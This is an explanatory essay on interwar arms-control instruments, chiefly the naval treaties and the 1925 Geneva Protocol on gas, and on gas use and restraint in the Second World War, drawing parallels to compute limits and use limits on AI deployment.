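# What interwar limits on the use of weapons teach about limiting how AI systems may be used

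## What did interwar governments limit, and what counts as a limit on use?

Between the two world wars, governments tried to agree on limits to the size of their armed forces, the weapons they built and how they fought. Their priorities came from the First World War, in which both sides had used poison gas, German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning, and aircraft had bombed cities far behind the front. After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan were also heading for a race in battleships. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a four-volume study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attributes the naval treaties largely to fear of what such a race would cost.

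The League of Nations, which the victors founded as part of the peace settlement, worked on disarmament in Geneva, but without the United States, whose Senate had rejected the peace treaty. The United States therefore convened its own conference in Washington in 1921–22. Its agenda, as the Press Association's *Washington Conference* cable reported it in September 1921, had one heading for naval armaments and another for "rules for the control of new agencies of warfare". Naval conferences followed in London in 1930 and 1935–36, and a general disarmament conference opened in Geneva in 1932 but made little progress.

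Governments face a similar choice over AI. They can cap developers' computing power or set rules for what AI systems may do, such as requiring a person to approve each strike. Interwar rules on use had mixed results. The European powers did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but the submarine rules collapsed almost at once and restraint in bombing lasted about a year.

### Numbers, types and uses

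A *quantity limit* caps how much of something a party may have. The best-known case is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The AI counterpart is a *compute limit*, which caps the computing power used to train or run AI systems.

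A *type limit* bans or caps a kind or design of weapon. At Versailles in 1919 the Allies denied Germany submarines, tanks and military aircraft. The Washington treaty also barred its parties from building a capital ship above 35,000 tons or arming any capital ship with guns of more than 16 inches in calibre. For AI, a type limit might ban building models specialised in designing pathogens, whatever the owner's purpose.

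A *use limit* restricts how a weapon or system may be used but leaves states free to own it. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but the Protocol did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Use limits on AI would include a rule that a human must approve each strike and a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions. Both concern an AI system's *deployment mode*, which is the task it is used for, the authority it is given and the human supervision it operates under.

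An idle weapon can violate a limit on possession but not a limit on use. A battleship over the Washington treaty's tonnage cap violated the treaty even in harbour, but a depot full of mustard gas did not violate the Geneva Protocol until somebody used the gas in war.

The London naval treaty of 1930 (the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) placed all three kinds of limit on submarines. It allowed the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan 52,700 tons of submarines each. Article 7 ruled out, with a few exceptions, any submarine above 2,000 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. Article 22 limited conduct by holding submarines to the *prize rules*, the older law of sea war under which a warship must stop and search a merchant ship, and make its crew safe, before sinking it. The only exceptions were for a ship that persistently refused to stop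 or actively resisted search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if calm conditions and nearby land or another vessel made them safe. The tonnage and design limits expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no expiry date.

Some clauses in the naval treaties read like limits on use but served to protect a cap. Under the 1930 treaty, a navy could keep certain surplus warships for training if it promised not to use them for "any combatant purpose". If the ship was a battleship, the navy also had to remove its conning tower, most of its side armour and any boilers beyond those needed for eighteen knots. Article 22, which required submarines to follow the prize rules, demanded no such alterations, so a submarine was physically the same whether or not its captain obeyed.

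### What "qualitative" meant in the 1930s

Diplomats of the period spoke of "quantitative" and "qualitative" disarmament. The second term referred to types of weapon, though a modern reader may easily take it to mean rules of conduct. In April 1932 the Geneva conference approved the principle of qualitative disarmament. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister at the Foreign Office, gave the House of Commons the wording (Hansard, 1932). The conference would select "certain classes or descriptions of weapons" whose "possession or use" all states would give up or place under international control. In a second resolution, it told the technical commissions to look for the weapons that were most offensive in character, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

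The phrase "possession or use" was somewhat ambiguous, and American proposals shared that ambiguity. *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, an official American account, reports that in February 1932 the delegate Hugh Gibson asked the conference to abolish submarines and lethal gases, put special restrictions on tanks and heavy mobile guns, and protect civilians against bombing from the air. His list mixed type limits with what could have become a use limit. In May 1933 President Roosevelt proposed eliminating offensive weapons from both possession and use. His proposal was in substance a type limit, because a ban on use adds little once a government has given up the weapon. A government that wanted to keep its bombers and accept rules about their targets was asking for a use limit.

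Burns and Urquidi keep to the older meaning. They divide interwar agreements into two classes. Geographic demilitarisation removed forces and weapons from a defined zone. Arms limitation held personnel and weapons to set levels, by number or by type, and they use "qualitative" limitation for matters such as warship design and the size of guns. They concede that two sets of agreements fit neither class. The armistices of 1918 combined elements of both. The submarine rules restricted attacks on unarmed merchant ships but left submarines free to attack warships. These rules did not remove forces from any zone or reduce the number or types of submarines.

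That exception deserves more weight than the study gives it. None of the study's 21 chapters covers the Geneva Protocol or the draft rules for air warfare, so the submarine rules were almost the only limit on use that its authors had to classify. (A government agency commissioned the study, but the judgments are the authors' own.) Anyone who relies on its two classes to describe interwar arms control will leave out the agreements that most resemble rules on the use of AI.

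### The main instruments

Eight instruments make up the core of the record.

| Instrument | What it limited | Whom it bound | Inspection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Quantity and type: size of forces; no submarines, tanks, military aircraft or gas | Germany | Yes, by Allied commissions | Germany evaded many terms; Hitler renounced the military clauses in 1935 |
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Quantity and type: mainly capital ships and aircraft carriers | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | None; exchange of ship data | Japan gave notice in 1934; expired at the end of 1936 |
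| Washington treaty on submarines and gas, 1922 | Use: no submarine war on merchant shipping, no gas in war | Nobody; five powers signed | None | Never took effect, because France did not ratify |
| Draft Hague air rules, 1923 | Use: bombing of military objectives only | Nobody | Only for specially protected monuments | Never adopted |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use: no gas or bacteriological weapons in war | Its parties, towards one another | None | In force since 1928 |
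| London naval treaty, 1930 | Quantity, type and use: smaller warships and submarines; prize rules | United States, British Commonwealth and Japan for the new tonnage caps | None; exchange of ship data | Caps expired at the end of 1936; submarine rules continued |
| London naval treaty, 1936 | Type: size and guns of warships | United States, Britain, France | None; advance notice of building | Lapsed with the coming of war |
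| Submarine protocol, 1936 | Use: the prize rules of 1930 | Its parties, 53 in all | None | Germany and the United States abandoned it in wartime |

The two failures of 1922–23 would have gone further than anything that came into force. Under the submarine and gas treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6*, 1922), any state could try a person who broke the rules on merchant ships as if for piracy, even if that person had acted under orders. The signatories also declared that submarines could not in practice destroy commerce without breaking the law, and so renounced that use entirely. France, which had misgivings about the submarine clauses, refused to ratify the treaty, so its gas article never came into force either.

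Jurists from six countries drafted the air rules at The Hague. They appear in lagen.nu's copy of the *Hague Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy, 1923*. Article 22 forbids bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Article 24 lists the legitimate targets and forbids attacking them where aircraft could not do so without bombarding the population indiscriminately. In 1930 a British minister told the Commons that the powers concerned had not been able to agree on the draft (Hansard, 1930).

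The 1936 agreements were what remained after larger schemes failed. Japan walked out of the London conference when Britain and the United States would not agree to let it have an equal fleet. This ended limits on fleet size among the major naval powers and left a treaty mainly about ship design. According to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, the submarine protocol of November 1936 repeated Article 22 of the 1930 treaty word for word so that states outside that treaty could accept the rules.

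### From signature to breakout

A treaty normally binds a state only after the state *ratifies* it, which means formally confirming it under the state's own constitution, often after a vote in parliament. The US Senate approved the submarine and gas treaty within two months of signature, but the treaty could not bind anyone until all five signatories had ratified it. States joined the Geneva Protocol one at a time. According to the list in Hansard (1955), France ratified in 1926, Germany in 1929 and the British Empire in 1930, so Britain joined two years after the protocol entered into force.

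A *reservation* is a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, narrows what it accepts. Several governments declared that the Geneva Protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. Zanders thinks these statements underlined what was already in the text, since the parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", as in a contract. If one side broke the protocol, the other was therefore free to *reply in kind*, meaning to answer with the same forbidden act. For this reason the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes the protocol as a no-first-use agreement. A state can threaten to reply in kind only if it has kept the weapon, so the freedom to own gas gave states a way to enforce the rule on its use. Under the later conventions on biological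 weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), by contrast, each party gives up the weapons and promises "never under any circumstances" to take them up again, whatever others do.

*Verification* is how parties find out whether others are keeping a rule. Germany was subject to the most intrusive form under Versailles. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, Allied commissions could go anywhere in the country as often as they wished, and the Germans had to supply documents and labour and pay the costs. The last of the three main commissions, the military one, withdrew in January 1927. The naval powers sent one another the dimensions and building dates of their ships and relied on naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad, to learn the rest. The rule on gas had no verification procedure. There was also little to verify in peacetime, because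 a state cannot break a rule about conduct in war until it is at war.

*Breakout* means abandoning a limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain from it before others respond. Notice periods in treaties are meant to slow this. A party to the Washington treaty had to give two years' notice to end it, though it could suspend most of its obligations if it went to war. The London treaty of 1936 allowed a party to drop restrictions three months after telling the others. The physical delay often matters more than the legal one. Building more battleships than a quota allowed took years, but a navy could abandon the prize rules just by sending its submarines a new order.

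### Owning and using an AI system

A battleship had no peaceful use, so a rival could learn much of what it needed to know by counting hulls. By contrast, the same AI model on the same chips can sort hospital records and rank targets for an air force. The two uses differ in the instructions, the data and equipment connected to the model, and whether a person has to approve what it proposes. A limit on compute would restrict the hospital as well as the air force, and an air force that stayed under the limit could still use its systems as it pleased. A limit on use restricts only the forbidden task, but it leaves outside observers without a forbidden object to look for. Interwar delegates faced the same difficulty with chemical weapons, because many of the war gases were *dual-use*, meaning that they had both peaceful and military uses. As Zanders recounts, the French delegate René Viviani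 told a League committee in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that preventing its manufacture would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Five years later, at Geneva, governments banned the use of poison gas but not its manufacture.

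## Why did governments ban the use of gas but not its manufacture?

Military advisers shared Viviani's doubts. In October 1920 a League commission of officers, answering a question from Britain, advised that limiting peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Zanders recounts that the officers thought gas was cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons if armies used it only against combatants. Fifteen months later, experts at the Washington conference extended this reasoning and recommended that gas remain a lawful weapon against armies and fleets.

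### The experts at Washington

The conference's sub-committee on gas reported on 6 January 1922. In their memorandum, which Zanders reprints, the experts held that nobody could prohibit, restrict or supervise research that might discover new war gases. They also held that nobody could restrict the manufacture of a particular gas, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. Some members thought that laws might cap the quantities produced, but the majority thought even that was impractical.

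The experts also thought it dangerous to rely on a promise not to use gas. Gas was so effective against unprepared armies that no nation dared trust an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break. A breach would also be hard to recognise, because high explosives give off poisonous gases of their own. After the first battle, an army might find men dead from gas and not know whether the enemy had used it deliberately. Either side could use such deaths as an excuse for a heavy gas attack.

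The experts concluded that the only practicable limit was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, as governments might do with high explosives. They disagreed about whether gas was a weapon like any other, but the five American, British and French members, whose countries knew it best, insisted that it was. British army figures gave them some support. The army counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gas casualties in the First World War, of whom 6,062, or about 3 per cent, died. Advocates of gas cited such numbers to present it as a weapon that wounds more often than it kills. Documents released much later showed that the official statistics had left out entire categories of casualties.

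The American delegation rejected the memorandum, although its own experts had helped to write it. President Harding had appointed an advisory committee to represent prominent American organisations at the conference, and it called for abolishing gas warfare as "abhorrent to civilization". According to *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on Zanders's research website, The Trench, the US Navy's General Board also recommended a ban without reservation. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, then drafted a resolution against any use of gas in war. The other powers accepted it, and it became Article V of the submarine and gas treaty that France later declined to ratify.

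Root and his colleagues refused to make a ban on use depend on controlling research or factories, though they did not show that the experts were wrong about either. This left open what would make governments keep the ban, and the delegates gave different answers. Root conceded that governments might break the rule under the stress of war, but he expected public opinion to punish an offender with "national ruin". Arthur Balfour of Britain relied more on preparation. According to The Spectator (1922), he recalled that Germany had almost brought disaster on the Allies in 1915 by breaking the existing law against gas when hardly anyone had prepared protection. Nations would therefore still have to guard against an unscrupulous enemy. The Canadian delegate, Sir Robert Borden, went further and said that even nations with no intention of using gas would have to study how to resist it and, if necessary,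 counter it. He did not expect the rule to stop such preparations.

The experts' claim that nobody could restrict manufacture needs qualification. Three years earlier the Allies had forbidden Germany to manufacture or import poison gas, in the same article of the Versailles treaty that Root cited in support of his resolution. They could consider such a ban because Germany had lost the war and had to admit their inspectors. At least part of the obstacle to a wider ban was that the victors would not accept one at home. The argument based on peacetime uses was sound, but it also suited governments that wanted to keep their gas. Zanders notes that none of the former belligerents was in a hurry to eliminate chemical warfare and that all continued their programmes.

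### The failure of the export ban at Geneva

The question came up again in May 1925, when 44 delegations met at Geneva to regulate the international arms trade. They had no mandate to write laws of war. Congressman Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed that states stop exporting gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". He acknowledged that someone would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and that countries that made gas could keep arming themselves while the rest could no longer buy it.

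The delegates never found a way to separate making chemicals for war from making them for peaceful uses. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), a blog article, reproduces the report that General de Marinis of Italy gave for the conference's military committee. He drew on scientists the League had consulted over the previous two years. André Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between making medicines and making the injurious substances used in war. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University warned that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". De Marinis concluded that a ban on the trade was impracticable in most cases and would be useless against a power with a large chemical industry, which had no need of imports.

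Burton's second difficulty mattered more to the smaller states. Colonel Tevfik Bey of Turkey argued that if some countries prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import the means to do so, and that the victim of a gas attack should have the right to reply with gas. Many governments worried less about how many states had chemical weapons than about one neighbour having them alone. Several in Europe saw an advantage in selling chemicals, technology and whole factories to less developed countries. An export ban would have made the imbalance worse. The Soviet Union's absence also worried governments, since its neighbours might give up gas while it did not.

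De Marinis presented this inequality as a supplementary argument, because it was political and his committee's task was technical. The argument probably mattered at least as much as the chemistry. When Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil summed up the committee's discussion, both conclusions he named concerned the danger to states that would be left at a disadvantage.

A ban on exporting gas also faced a legal obstacle. The draft treaty on the arms trade let governments license exports only of weapons whose use international law did not prohibit, so the delegates had to establish whether the law prohibited the use of gas. Their legal committee could not agree that it did, because the 1922 treaty had never come into force and the ban in the Versailles treaty was addressed to Germany. By late May almost everyone on the military committee accepted that a ban on trade had little value without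 a general ban on use. The British delegate Colonel Lowe said that "merely to prohibit the export of gas would not prevent its use".

The military committee wanted to leave the ban on use to a special conference. On 5 June a Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, objected to the delay. Burton replied that more than forty states were already present and that Article V of the Washington treaty gave them a text. He added that President Coolidge was ready to call his own conference if they could not act. Three days later General Sosnkowski of Poland asked the delegates to include bacteriological warfare, arguing that nobody could confine germs to a chosen area after releasing them. Burton accepted at once, and on 17 June delegates began signing a separate protocol.

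After weeks of deadlock over trade, governments agreed on the rule on use in less than two weeks. It helped that a text already existed and that the commitment was modest, since no government had to close a factory, destroy a shell or admit an inspector.

### What the Protocol required

The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) is about a page long. Its preamble says that civilised opinion has condemned the use in war of such gases and of "all analogous liquids materials or devices". In the operative sentence, the parties "accept this prohibition", extend it to bacteriological methods and "agree to be bound as between themselves".

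The Protocol describes the weapons broadly but prohibits only their use in war, and it has no clause on investigating complaints or punishing offenders. The words "as between themselves" narrow the obligation further. Under the closing paragraph, a signatory is bound from the day it deposits its ratification, and then only towards states that have already deposited theirs. The Protocol thus created mutual promises between pairs of states, and the number of these promises grew as more states joined.

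For a state that joined with the usual reservation, the position towards a particular enemy was as follows.

| The enemy | Did the Protocol forbid using gas against it? |
|---|---|
| A party that had not used gas, and whose allies had not | Yes |
| A party that had used gas | No |
| A party whose ally had used gas | No |
| A state that had never joined | No |
| A colony in revolt or another non-state force | No, on Zanders's reading |

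The last row described a war already under way. Spain used gas against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927, before, during and after the negotiations.

Zanders sees the reservations as underlining what was already in the text. That is true for an enemy that never joined the Protocol, but less obviously true for the enemy's allies. The Protocol does not mention breaches, so nothing in it releases a party from its promise to one state because another state has broken its own. A government that wanted a clear right to reply in kind therefore had good reason to state it in a reservation.

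States were restrained only in the case described in the first row of the table. A general staff could not know in peacetime which case its next war would fall under. In every other case, it had a reason to stock gas, and the Protocol allowed it to. As Arms Control Law notes, the share of independent states with an offensive chemical weapons programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

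The Protocol entered into force on 8 February 1928. The United States had proposed the text, and both it and Japan had signed, but Japan did not ratify until 1970, and the United States was one of the last major powers to do so, in 1975. The treaty therefore bound neither country during the Second World War. President Roosevelt nevertheless declared in June 1943 that the general opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed such weapons. The American government also believed that the rule against first use had by then become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty (NTI). But the Senate returned the Protocol to President Truman unratified in 1949.

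### Defining a weapon by its purpose

According to slides from The Trench (2015), diplomats saw by the late 1920s that preventing chemical warfare meant prohibiting peacetime preparations for it. This brought back the problem of dual-use chemicals. The Geneva disarmament conference referred the problem to a special committee, which gave its first answer on 31 May 1932 in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932).

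The conference had asked its committees to identify types of weapon, but a gas with industrial uses is not a type of weapon in the way a submarine is. The special committee therefore recommended a ban based on purpose. It would cover the use of any noxious substance, natural or synthetic, "for the purpose of injuring an adversary", whatever its physical state or method of delivery. This approach grew into the *general purpose criterion*, a definition that prohibits a substance based on why someone holds or uses it, regardless of its composition. A waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water under such a definition, but an army may not put it in artillery shells.

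In the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (13 December 1932), experts from ten countries explained why they distrusted the obvious alternative, a list of forbidden chemicals. They knew of a few substances, such as mustard gas, that had been used only in war. But manufacturers could make mustard gas quickly from common ingredients, and any list would soon be out of date as chemists discovered new poisons or found peaceful uses for old ones. Equipment was no easier to single out, because an army could improvise with smoke shells, commercial gas cylinders, crop sprayers or aeroplanes fitted for sky-writing.

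A definition by purpose avoided these problems but required proof of what a government intended. The committee considered a system in which manufacture, imports and stocks would remain unrestricted and only the intention to use them for chemical warfare would be illegal. It found little that would count as proof. A state that promoted arsenic compounds might be fighting tropical disease. Unusually large stocks might reflect a change of fashion in dyes or an expected plague of insects. The clearest warning sign would be a government ordering for itself a substance with no known use except war, but even then it could only be asked to justify the order.

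The committee did not favor inspection either. So many chemicals could be turned into others that inspectors would have to supervise practically the whole industry, exposing its trade secrets. Firms could still evade them by storing half-finished products or stockpiling spare parts to conceal a factory's true capacity. States could also convert their factories once war began, so inspection would only delay gas warfare. The committee judged that, apart from its moral value, a ban on preparations was "not of much practical effect".

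The experts had more to suggest about detecting the use of gas. Some gases leave traces on the ground for only a few hours, so the experts proposed that the senior foreign diplomat in the attacked country should summon neutral specialists from a list drawn up in advance. This partly answered the fear at Washington that armies would mistake the fumes of high explosives for a gas attack.

Reprisals were harder to deal with. Allowing victims to reply with gas would tempt every state to prepare for it in advance, but forbidding such replies would leave an aggressor with less to fear from using gas. The committee suggested that victims begin preparing reprisals only after an official finding of a breach, and that other states then send them experts and supplies. A threatened country would have had to trust that this help would arrive in time. No government had to decide whether to rely on it,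 because the conference ended in 1934 without adopting the draft disarmament treaty, in which the complete general purpose criterion first appeared.

### From use to possession

The criterion survived in two later treaties. Arms Control Law draws a general lesson from this sequence: without a worldwide ban on use, states could not legally restrict any other activity connected with the weapon. The debates of 1925 support this as a point of law. A treaty can define a weapon by its purpose only if the law already forbids that purpose, and the same would be true of a rule on an AI system's deployment mode. The lesson is weaker as a prediction that a ban on use will lead to further limits. Such a ban gave governments a legal basis for giving up the weapon, but they still had to want to give it up. Forty-seven years passed between the Protocol and the first of the later treaties, and the rules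 on submarine warfare never led to a ban on submarines.

President Nixon had already renounced the American biological arsenal in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention's parties may keep germs and toxins for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes, but only in types and quantities that those purposes justify. The article that bans possession does not mention use. The drafters left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol and stated that nothing in the new convention weakened it. They included no system of inspection.

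The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same test of purpose to toxic chemicals, and it also bans their use outright. Its lists of chemicals determine what inspectors monitor, not what is forbidden, so a newly invented poison that appears on no list is still a chemical weapon if somebody makes it for war. This overcomes the League experts' objection to lists. Their objection to foreign inspectors in chemical factories could be overcome only if governments agreed to admit the inspectors, and by 1993 governments were willing to do so. Because the two conventions leave no right to reply in kind, most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations.

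## Did the ban on gas hold?

Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, broke it less than eight years after it came into force. Italian forces invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 and were using gas there by December. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol and so was not bound by it, used gas in China from the late 1930s. Germany and its enemies fought in Europe for more than five years and, apart from a few isolated incidents, did not use their large stocks of gas.

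### Italy in Ethiopia

The Protocol covered the war in Ethiopia. Italy had ratified it in April 1928, and Ethiopia joined thirteen days before the invasion. Neither country appears to have made a reservation (Grip and Hart, *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, 2009).

Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas in late December 1935, after an Ethiopian offensive had checked the Italian advance and cut some of its supply lines. They then used mustard gas against soldiers who had no protective clothing. In April 1936 the Ethiopian government sent the League a list of thirteen attacks between 22 December and 7 April. An American military intelligence bulletin of 1941 gave totals of 4,336 mustard-gas bombs and 540 irritant bombs. Casualty estimates are much less reliable. A Soviet work of 1962 attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, while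 Emperor Haile Selassie told the League that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

The League had plenty of evidence. Ethiopia first protested by telegram on 30 December 1935. Foreign medical staff with the Red Cross ambulances described the smell and appearance of the gas and the wounds it caused. Some of them were captured by the Italians and later reported that their captors had made them sign statements denying that Italy used gas. A Dr Belau testified to two members of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva on 23 March 1936, and the League printed the testimony. Italian bombing also damaged most of the Red Cross and Red Crescent field hospitals on the Ethiopian side, directly or indirectly, according to the ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs*.

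The ICRC kept silent about the gas. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of its conduct in the war, quotes the minutes of a meeting on 3 July 1936. Miss Odier, one of the two members who had heard Belau, asked how the committee could reconcile its duty of silence with the duty to voice the human conscience. The president, Max Huber, replied that they had kept silent because they did not know the truth. This is hard to accept, given what had reached Geneva by then. The head of the secretariat, Etienne Clouzot, had access to all the first-hand reports but still doubted them. Italy had decorated him a month after the invasion. The ICRC later changed its policy, and in 1967, when its staff found evidence of gas in Yemen, it publicly condemned the use twice.

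Italy argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas in retaliation for war crimes. It accused the Ethiopians of using dumdum bullets, which expand on impact, and of atrocities against non-combatants. Grip and Hart write that both armies committed atrocities. *Force versus law* calls the retaliation argument "a pure lie", and the dates of Mussolini's messages undermine it. On 27 October 1935 he justified gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance", and on 16 December he cited supreme reasons of defence. He first mentioned the enemy's methods of war on 28 December, after the attacks had begun.

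The League took no effective action. Its decisions required consensus, and Britain and France, its strongest members, saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Haile Selassie complained that the League had even let Italy move troops through the Suez Canal. Italy annexed Ethiopia in May 1936 and did not officially admit using gas until 1996. Other armies concluded from the war that they needed good protection against gas despite the ban.

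### Japan in China

China first complained to the League of Nations in 1937, accusing Japan of using mustard gas, phosgene and tear gas. There are few reliable figures for how much gas Japan used. A 1946 American evaluation put its total wartime supply at about 7,500 tons, the smallest of any major programme.

Historians disagree about who gave the orders. The 1971 history of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributes the decision to the Army General Staff, and says that using gas against the Western powers would have required the Emperor's approval. In *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), the historian Barton Bernstein agrees with President Roosevelt that local commanders were responsible.

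Roosevelt had reason to care who was responsible, because he had promised to respond. On 5 June 1942 he warned that if Japan persisted in using gas against China, the United States would treat it as an attack on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Reports that Japan was using gas kept arriving, but he did not retaliate.

Britain went further in avoiding the issue. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) says that reports in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas. The British army preferred to ignore them, because retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. In 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Marion Girard Dorsey, a historian of Allied gas policy, is more sympathetic. In his 2024 EuropeNow review of her book, *Holding Their Breath*, Richard Overy agrees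 with her that the Allies needed solid proof that the enemy had approved the use of gas, and did not have it. Both accounts may be right about the documents, but governments that did not want to retaliate had good reason to set a high standard of proof.

### Incidents that did not start a gas war

Germany had about 12,000 tons of chemical agents when war broke out in 1939, but had loaded only a small part into weapons. The United States had about 500 tons when it entered the war. By 1945 American output had reached about 135,000 tons, German output about 70,000 and British output between 35,000 and 40,000. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had good figures for Soviet stocks, though German intelligence believed they were very large.

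With so much gas available, accidents and false alarms were likely. In September 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jaslo, killing and injuring several Germans. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German field units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard-gas wounds, but the units' superiors decided that at most one gas bomb had fallen and took no action.

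In October 1943 the Germans briefly mistook a British raid on Kassel for a gas attack, the mistake that the Washington experts had feared in 1922. The raid killed more than 5,000 people, about 70 per cent of whom died of asphyxiation in the fires. The colours of the bodies convinced the Germans that the British had dropped gas, and they took steps to retaliate. Post-mortem examinations then showed that they were wrong (SIPRI).

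The worst accident involved Allied gas. In December 1943 German bombers attacked the harbour at Bari in Italy and hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The Allies kept such bombs close to the front to retaliate if Germany used gas. The gas spread through the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted over the town. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died at Bari as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies imposed strict censorship and allowed doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When the British and American chiefs realised that they could not keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement admitting it and repeating that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.

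The secrecy was meant to keep the Germans from learning of gas stocks so near the front, since they might have expected an attack and struck first. The stocks were there to deter a breach of the ban, but they had created the danger of one. Because of the secrecy, the victims' doctors did not know what they were treating.

### Plans to use gas first

Britain came close to using gas first in 1940, when it expected a German invasion. Both countries were parties to the Protocol and had exchanged pledges at the start of the war not to use gas first. SIPRI nevertheless finds some evidence that Britain would have used gas on German troops who had landed. Planners thought that ordinary weapons would almost certainly be enough, but that keeping the Germans off the beaches mattered more than any constraint on gas.

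Four years later, when the Allies were the invaders, General Omar Bradley commanded the American landing forces. He wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach could have made them lose their foothold, and that he was "vastly relieved" when none came. A British officer who had worked on an Allied study in 1943 recalled that gas would not have decided the bombing campaign against Germany, but that German gas on the Normandy beaches would have been decisive.

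In June 1944 Germany began its V-1 flying-bomb attacks on Britain. They killed 2,700 people, and Winston Churchill, the prime minister, wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas. He asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would be worthwhile. He would use it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and he dismissed moral objections as mere fashion. The advisers recommended against it. Bernstein recounts that they argued gas would draw aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and might lead Germany to retaliate against England and possibly against Allied prisoners. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not resist "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

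German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which the Allies lacked and which were far more poisonous than the gases of the First World War. The Allies had no confirmed intelligence of them until they captured the first stocks in April 1945. In the autumn of 1944 three leading Nazis, Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, pressed for their use. Hitler had rejected gas until then, but he suggested at a conference that it might stop the Soviet advance. No one spoke in favour, and he dropped the subject. Goebbels called for nerve agents again after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Much of this comes from Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who testified at Nuremberg that he had diverted raw materials away from the gas factories. He was a defendant and had reason to stress his own resistance.

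The American debate lasted longest. In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon attributes the Senate's failure to ratify the Protocol to the army's Chemical Warfare Service and its supporters in Congress, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. In December 1943, after heavy losses at Tarawa in the Pacific, General Porter, the head of the service, asked permission to use gas against Japan. General Handy of the army's Operations Division refused because Germany might then use gas against the coming landings in France.

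Germany's surrender removed that objection. On 29 May 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed gas to the secretary of war for use against Japanese soldiers who fought to the death in caves and bunkers. He considered it "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers". General MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, was willing to use any kind of gas against Japan itself. In June, a paper by Marshall's planners argued that gas would save American lives and that an education programme could win over the public. About three quarters of Americans had opposed first use around the time of Tarawa, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 per cent already supported it.

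It is unclear whether the proposal reached President Truman. The National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* says that Marshall raised it with Truman in May and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy of using gas only in retaliation. Bernstein concludes that Marshall apparently never did. The army's briefing paper for the Potsdam conference in July fits Bernstein's version better, since it mentions only informal discussion among the service chiefs and says the decision would have to be made at the highest level. The atomic bombs and Japan's surrender then ended the discussion.

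### Why the stocks stayed unused

*Fear of a reply in kind* has the best support in wartime documents. Handy's refusal in 1943 and the British advice of 1944 both relied on it. SIPRI considers it the main constraint on the Allies for most of the war, and on Germany once it had lost control of the air. A reply might fall on an unprepared ally or on civilians, or come months later when the first user was most exposed. Each side also overestimated the other. The Germans could not believe that the Allies had no nerve agents, and they took a sudden American silence about insecticides as a sign of secret work on nerve agents, when it was actually due to the development of DDT.

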